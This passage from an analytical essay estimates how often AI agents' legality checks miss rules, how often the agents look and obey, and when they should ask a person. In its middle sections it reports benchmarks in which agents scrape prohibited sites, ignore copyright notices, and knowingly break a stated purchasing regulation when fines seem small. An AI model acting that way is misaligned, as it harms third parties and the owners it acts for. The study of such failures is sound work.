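Several rules can govern one act, as with the drone flight in a national park. If an agent has an independent 89% chance of finding each of five rules, it finds all five only 56% of the time (0.89 to the fifth power). This matters most when the rules set conditions, such as a permit, a fee and a notice period, because an agent that meets four of five conditions still breaks the law. Outright bans are easier to catch, because if each of the five rules forbids the act, the agent needs to find only one. It would miss all five about once in 62,000 cases.

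Misses are probably not independent, since about a third of STARA's misses came from two of the 40 types of question. If a check always found all five rules or none, it would find all five 89% of the time. The true figure is probably between 56% and 89%.

Dependence also changes how much the number of missed acts can vary. If the 200 unlawful acts in the example break 200 unrelated rules, STARA will usually miss between 13 and 31 of them. But they might all break the same rule, such as a city permit requirement that applies to every sale. If the agent researches that rule once and reuses the result, there is an 89% chance that it misses nothing and an 11% chance that it breaks the rule 200 times. The average is 22 in both cases.

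The problem is worse when many businesses use the same model. If the model overlooks a permit requirement, it may break that requirement for all of them, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake breaks it in one office.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on general tests, not legal ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about double the baselines. More accurate models agreed with each other more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

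These figures show how often models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. An owner planning a second search needs a different number, the chance c that the second search misses a rule that the first one missed. Together, the two searches miss

(1 − r) × c

of the rules. If the second search were independent of the first and as good as STARA, c would be 11% and the two would miss about two of the 200 violations. If c were 60%, they would miss 13, and if it were 100%, the second search would achieve nothing. No study of legal research tools appears to report c.

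If the agent combines its searches by majority vote, which did not help in the Colombian study, it discards any warning that only one model gives. A legality check can investigate every warning instead, but this produces more false alarms, about 960 rather than 490 if two independent checks each have STARA's false-alarm rate.

### Unequal harm and changing law

The formulas count a late form and an illegal release of patient records as one violation each. Models probably know serious and widely discussed prohibitions best, so the violations they miss may do less harm than the average violation. But the rules on a particular chemical or medical device can be both obscure and important.

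Recall also falls as the law changes. If 4% of the rules an agent needs are new or stricter each year, and the agent updates its list of rules once a year, about 2% of the list is out of date on average, which lowers a recall of 89% to about 87%. An agent can watch the Federal Register for proposed regulations, but a change to a county code may be much harder to notice.

### Whether agents look, and whether they obey

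The calculations so far assume that the agent always runs the check and always obeys the result. Researchers have recently begun to test both assumptions by giving agents ordinary tasks that have legal limits.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) asked six agents to scrape, or automatically collect content from, the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. These restrictions are private, not statutes or regulations, but the benchmark tests the same habit of looking for a limit before acting. It measured how often an agent held back on sites that prohibited scraping, which corresponds to r, and on sites that did not, which corresponds to f.

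When told only to scrape the page, five of the six agents almost never refrained on sites that prohibited scraping. The sixth, xAI's Grok, refrained 11% of the time. The table shows how the instructions changed the results for two of the agents, and how people did on a comparable task.

| Who, and with what instructions | Held back where the site prohibits scraping | Held back where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
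| Claude Opus 4.6, told to comply with the site's terms | 40.1% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, given the text of the terms | 83.6% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to ignore the terms | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to comply with the site's terms | 26.8% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the text of the terms | 75.2% | 1.5% |
| People, bare instruction | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| People, strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% |

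When the instructions included links, GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service 83% of the time and robots.txt every time, but it held back from scraping on only 14% of the prohibited sites. Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations, and the agents had stated a reason in 535 of them. In about 70% of those 535, the agent decided that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms of service. An agent would make the same mistake if it read a zoning code that allows a food stall but not the health code that requires a licence for it.

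The abstract describes human compliance as comparable to the agents', but with the bare instruction, people held back about ten times as often as most agents. Much of that caution was indiscriminate, since people also held back on 39% of the sites with no prohibition. The 180 participants pressed a button in an online study, which may have made them warier than they would be at work. Loading one public page is a mild breach, so agents might behave better when the harm is obvious.

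*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on choosing a picture for a web page, a T-shirt or a slide deck. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half belonged to a commercial library. They looked alike, so an agent could tell which were protected only by reading the copyright notice attached to each file. An agent choosing at random would pick a protected picture half the time. With neutral instructions, the 11 models did so in 38% to 50% of runs, and people did so 36% of the time.

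A reminder to respect intellectual property cut the models' rate to between 10% and 25%, and people's to between 0% and 7%. The human figures seem to come from about 15 people for each combination of task and instruction, so the gap between people and the best models is uncertain. But the drop in the agents' rate shows that they could read the notices and mostly hadn't thought to. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations and found that in about 45% the agent had never opened the notice. In another 25% the agent had read the notice but disregarded it, for example by assuming that the owner must already have the rights to any file in the project folder.

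Agents sometimes break a rule in their instructions. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as purchasing assistants and told them about a state regulation on buying from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models always complied. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still always complied.

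Across the study's conditions, average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. These averages appear to include prompts that said certification was not mandatory, where choosing the cheaper supplier broke no rule, so they may understate how often the models obeyed the law. Still, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so most violations were not failures to find the rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for similar behaviour, where agents knowingly break a limit to improve a performance figure.

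It isn't clear how much an agent gains from having the text of the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless-sounding requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of runs, and adding the relevant legislation made a negligible difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested that way. The large gains in ScrapeBench may reflect how plainly a website's terms forbid scraping. The EU result is weaker evidence because the study discarded runs in which the model did not use the necessary tool, which were about 70% of runs in the worst category.

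Other tests leave the limit unstated. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) found that the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios that depended on unstated requirements, such as privacy, though these were not specifically legal. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) used 240 tasks tied to real regulations and reported that leading models frequently prioritized finishing the task over following the regulation.

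Sometimes an agent could search the law perfectly and still break it, because it can't see the facts that make an act a violation. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study this problem for company policies. A legal example would be an agent that knows it may not sell alcohol to minors but has no record of the customer's age.

For an agent that decides for itself when to look, recall is only one of three factors:

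share of violations stopped = chance that it looks × r × chance that it obeys

If an agent looked for the relevant law 60% of the time, had STARA's recall and obeyed 90% of what it found, it would avoid 48% of violations and commit 104 of the 200 in the example. The 60% and 90% are made up, but they illustrate why better legal search alone can't solve the problem. Software that runs the check before every act prevents failures to look, if its developers have correctly decided what counts as an act.

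### When to ask a person

O'Keefe and colleagues think that a law-following agent should sometimes consult a lawyer, but that doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient. An owner can decide when the agent should consult one by comparing costs.

Let q be the chance that an act is unlawful, given the result of the check. Let H be the harm if an unlawful act goes ahead, C the cost of asking a person (including the delay), and h the chance that the person would catch the violation. Going ahead without asking costs qH on average. Asking costs C and still leaves an average harm of q(1 − h)H, because people miss rules too. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

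q × h × H > C, or H > C / (q × h)

Suppose that asking a person costs $40 and that the person catches 80% of violations. The table uses the earlier example to show how large the possible harm must be for asking to be worth the cost.

| Check | Ask about an act the check cleared if the harm exceeds | Ask about an act the check flagged if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | $3,200 | $900 |
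| Westlaw AI | $10,900 | $1,700 |
| STARA, corrected | $21,200 | $190 |

STARA is more reliable than the other tools when it finds no rule, so fewer of the acts it clears need review by a person. More of the acts it flags do, because its warnings are also more reliable. If the agent asked a person about every act that STARA cleared, the 9,332 questions would cost about $373,000 and catch about 18 violations.

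Asking costs much less per act when one answer covers many acts. If the agent repeats the same kind of act n times, asking is worthwhile when the harm H from each act exceeds C / (n × q × h). For 1,000 similar sales, STARA's threshold drops from $21,200 to about $21. An agent should therefore usually ask before it starts a new kind of work or enters a new city, rather than before each sale. This also guards against the worst case, in which the agent breaks one undiscovered rule hundreds of times.

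If the check flags an act worth less than $40 to the owner, the agent can drop it instead of asking about it.

The rule is hard to apply because an agent that hasn't found a legal rule doesn't know the penalty for breaking it. It has to estimate H from the act itself, for example from whether the act can be undone and whether it could hurt someone. The value of q should come from measured error rates for that kind of act, because a model's stated confidence is unreliable unless it has been checked against questions with known answers.

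H must also include harm to other people, not just the likely fine. Otherwise, agents following the rule would take little care over weakly enforced laws, which resembles the reasoning that Okamoto and colleagues found in some of their models. The rule applies only while the agent is unsure whether the law forbids an act. Once a search or a person has found that it does, a law-following agent should not weigh the fine against the savings.

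### Whether such error rates are tolerable

These numbers may mean that no agent should rely on its own legality check. Even the best system would let through 22 unlawful acts in 10,000, and the questions behind that estimate were probably easier than those an agent would face. A recall of 89% is far below 99.5%. Agents in the tests also often failed to look for a limit or ignored one they had found.

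The other reading is that an imperfect agent can still break the law less often than its owner would. Most people never look up the law for their everyday acts, which in the example would mean 200 violations instead of 22. The Department of Labor's lawyers missed about one in six of the provisions they were compiling, and a check with their recall would let through about 34 violations.

Agents can also do things that would be impractical for most people, such as searching a whole code several times with different wording or listing the rules for a task before starting it. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service agents in regulated industries, uses "rule cards" that link each legal provision to the behaviour it requires in a given scenario and to the evidence that would show compliance. The cards are used to grade agents, but an agent could work from similar ones.

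Listing rules in advance also makes careful research practical. STARA takes about 20 minutes to answer a batch of five questions for one state. Running one batch before each of 10,000 acts, one after another, would take 139 days. If the acts fell into 50 kinds, running one batch for each kind would take about 17 hours.

However, an agent with an outdated list might follow it without checking for changes. When Imperial and colleagues pasted the websites' policies into the prompt along with a strong legal warning, most agents stopped consulting the live versions. Claude opened robots.txt every time when it was given only a link, but just 1.6% of the time when it was given the text. The software around the agent would therefore have to refresh the list.

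When people and agents had the same instruction to respect copyright, people broke the rule less often than any of the models did. If an agent performs ten times as many acts as the person it replaces, its violation rate must be a tenth of that person's to keep the total number of violations the same.

Both readings rely on numbers that nobody has measured, the most basic of which is p. Lawyers could estimate it by taking 1,000 acts at random from an agent's records and researching each one thoroughly. If they found 20 violations, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 3%. They should use the same method to check the acts of people doing the same work, because the second reading depends on people's rate being at least as high as the agent's.

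Recall has to be tested without mentioning the law. Researchers could give agents ordinary tasks that would break known rules, including county ordinances and agency regulations, and count how often the agents stop. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent misses no more than 0.5% of violations would take about 600 such tasks with no misses. Recording whether each failure happened because the agent didn't look for the rule, didn't find it or didn't obey it would show what to fix.

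The researchers could then run a second search, with a different model or database, to see whether it could find the rules the first one missed. If it found most of them, repeated searching would make agents much safer at little expense. If it missed nearly all of them, more searching would add expense and false alarms without preventing many violations, and owners would have to rely on better collections of local law or on asking people.
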